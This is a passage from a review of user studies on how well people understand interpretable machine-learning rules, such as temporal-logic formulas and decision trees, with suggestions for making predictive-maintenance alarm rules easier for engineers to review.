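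The participants approved formulas too readily. When a formula allowed the team to lose, the participants misjudged it more often than not. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to do somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues showed the formulas in logical symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree. The participants tended to prefer the English, but no format led to significantly more correct answers.

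This bias towards approval is a serious problem for reviews of learned rules, since their purpose is to find the bad ones. But the task was harder than understanding an alarm, because participants had to consider every plan that a formula allowed, whereas a technician only has to compare one machine's readings with one rule. The formulas, at 17 to 49 symbols, were also all longer than the disk formula.

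Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers with training in logic judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher in that study, perhaps partly because there were only two possible answers. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that engineers can review a whole pool of rules than that they can read the rule behind an alarm.

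Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether working through examples would help. They gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers. Before answering, some had to draw routes that obeyed the formula. Others did the same but could save a route only if a program confirmed that it obeyed the formula. A control group answered without drawing routes.

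| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and received feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time. The analysis included only 13 to 15 people per group, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the formula they were supposed to obey, which means many participants had misread it.

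### Experiments with other simple models

People do better with small decision trees. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked members of the public to calculate a model's output by hand, then work out the output for a slightly different input. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and each percentage in the table is based on 930 answers.

| Model | Original input | Changed input |
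|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The networks had to be small enough for people to calculate by hand, so a tree's advantage over a realistic network would be larger. A path through a tree is a rule, so these results support the claim that people can follow rules.

Being able to follow a model's calculation does not necessarily help people judge whether its answer is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features, while others saw the model as a black box.

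As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. They were also no better at noticing its errors. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

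Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In their last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Similarly, a technician using a disk rule could confirm that the error count is above 20 but miss that it jumped from zero to 65,535 in a day, a jump that suggests a communication fault.

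*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports one study of 168 people who worked in education, about students at risk of failing, and another of 168 people who worked in real estate, about house prices. Each person saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, which was either a decision tree or a linear regression. They had to predict each model's output for one case and name the model's most important feature.

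Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Participants who saw a decision tree often chose the feature at its root or at one of its ends as the most important, even though the researchers had shown them the correct ranking. A technician might similarly assume that the first condition in a rule is the most important, although the order of conditions joined by "and" has no meaning.

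This result is weaker evidence against rules than it may seem. Participants with a black box also received a ranking of its features, so they could often guess a sensible output from the ranking and their own experience. The task therefore measured whether people could predict a model's output, which they can do without knowing how the model reached it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some participants, because it was about the whole model but came with a single case. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand.

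### Little evidence from maintenance staff

Evidence from people who maintain machines is very limited. No controlled trial appears to have compared technicians given learned rules with technicians given black-box alarms. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) notes that many explanations have no intended audience beyond the model's designer, although mechanics, managers and developers may need different ones.

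The closest evidence comes from computer operations. In *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* (2023), practitioners rated a language model's explanations of unusual log entries for usefulness and readability. One said such explanations help engineers decide more quickly whether an alarm is credible. But the study did not measure how quickly or correctly engineers acted, and the explanations were prose rather than detection rules. In Rudin's New York project, power engineers helped find errors in the data, which is encouraging, but the project had no comparison group.

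An operator could run a useful trial without much difficulty by randomly giving technicians the rule behind each alarm, a SHAP chart or the alarm alone, and measuring how long they take to find the fault. The trial could also include some false alarms to see how many they dismiss.

### What could make rules easier to use

Limiting the length of rules probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula found it harder to predict the model's output and made larger errors in their own estimates. Siu and colleagues found that people made slightly more mistakes with longer formulas, but the difference was not statistically significant. A limit may reduce accuracy only slightly, as Kodavanti and colleagues found when they rewarded brevity on the heart-disease data.

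An operator should also limit the number of rules. One way is to start with the rule that catches the most failures on a validation set, then repeatedly add the rule that catches the most of the remaining failures, and stop when a new rule catches only one or two more. This could shrink the chemical plant's pool of rules considerably, because the pool kept growing long after detection was perfect.

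Translating rules into plain language makes them less intimidating but can introduce misunderstandings. The disk rule might become "replace a drive once it has run for 28,102 hours and has ever reported 20 or more errors". Some readers would assume the errors must occur after the 28,102 hours, which the formula does not require. Hurley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reading natural-language specifications relied on everyday shortcuts instead of logic. An operator should therefore keep the formula next to the translation.

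Examples can show engineers what a rule misses. For the disk rule, a program could show the engineer a drive with 10,000 hours and 600 uncorrectable errors, which would not trigger the alarm. Most engineers would want to replace that drive, so they would see that the pool needs another rule for young drives. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such borderline cases automatically by searching for traces with robustness near zero. They have not tested this on people, but the note about unusual apartments is some evidence that pointing out odd cases works.

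*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that plots example signals for a formula so that users can check whether the formula means what they intended. Its developers found it useful even for people with a background in logic, but they based this on their own experience, not a user study.

Another approach lets engineers choose a rule without reading formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that shows a person example traces and asks whether each is acceptable. It can also ask questions in plain language. Each answer about a trace eliminates every formula that conflicts with it. If each answer eliminated half the candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to one. But one wrong answer could eliminate the right formula. The published example uses a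 simulated teacher, so it does not show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

Expert review before deployment is sensible, but reviewers may approve bad rules. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several rules and asking which one is valid, instead of asking them to approve a single rule. Asking engineers for their own judgement before they see the rules may also help. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated prices before they saw the model. Those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, although this comparison was not randomised.

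An operator can measure how well its reviewers catch bad rules by mixing a few deliberately wrong ones in with the learned rules, such as one that raises an alarm when the error count is below 20. If the reviewers approve many of these, their approval of the learned rules is weak evidence that those rules are correct.
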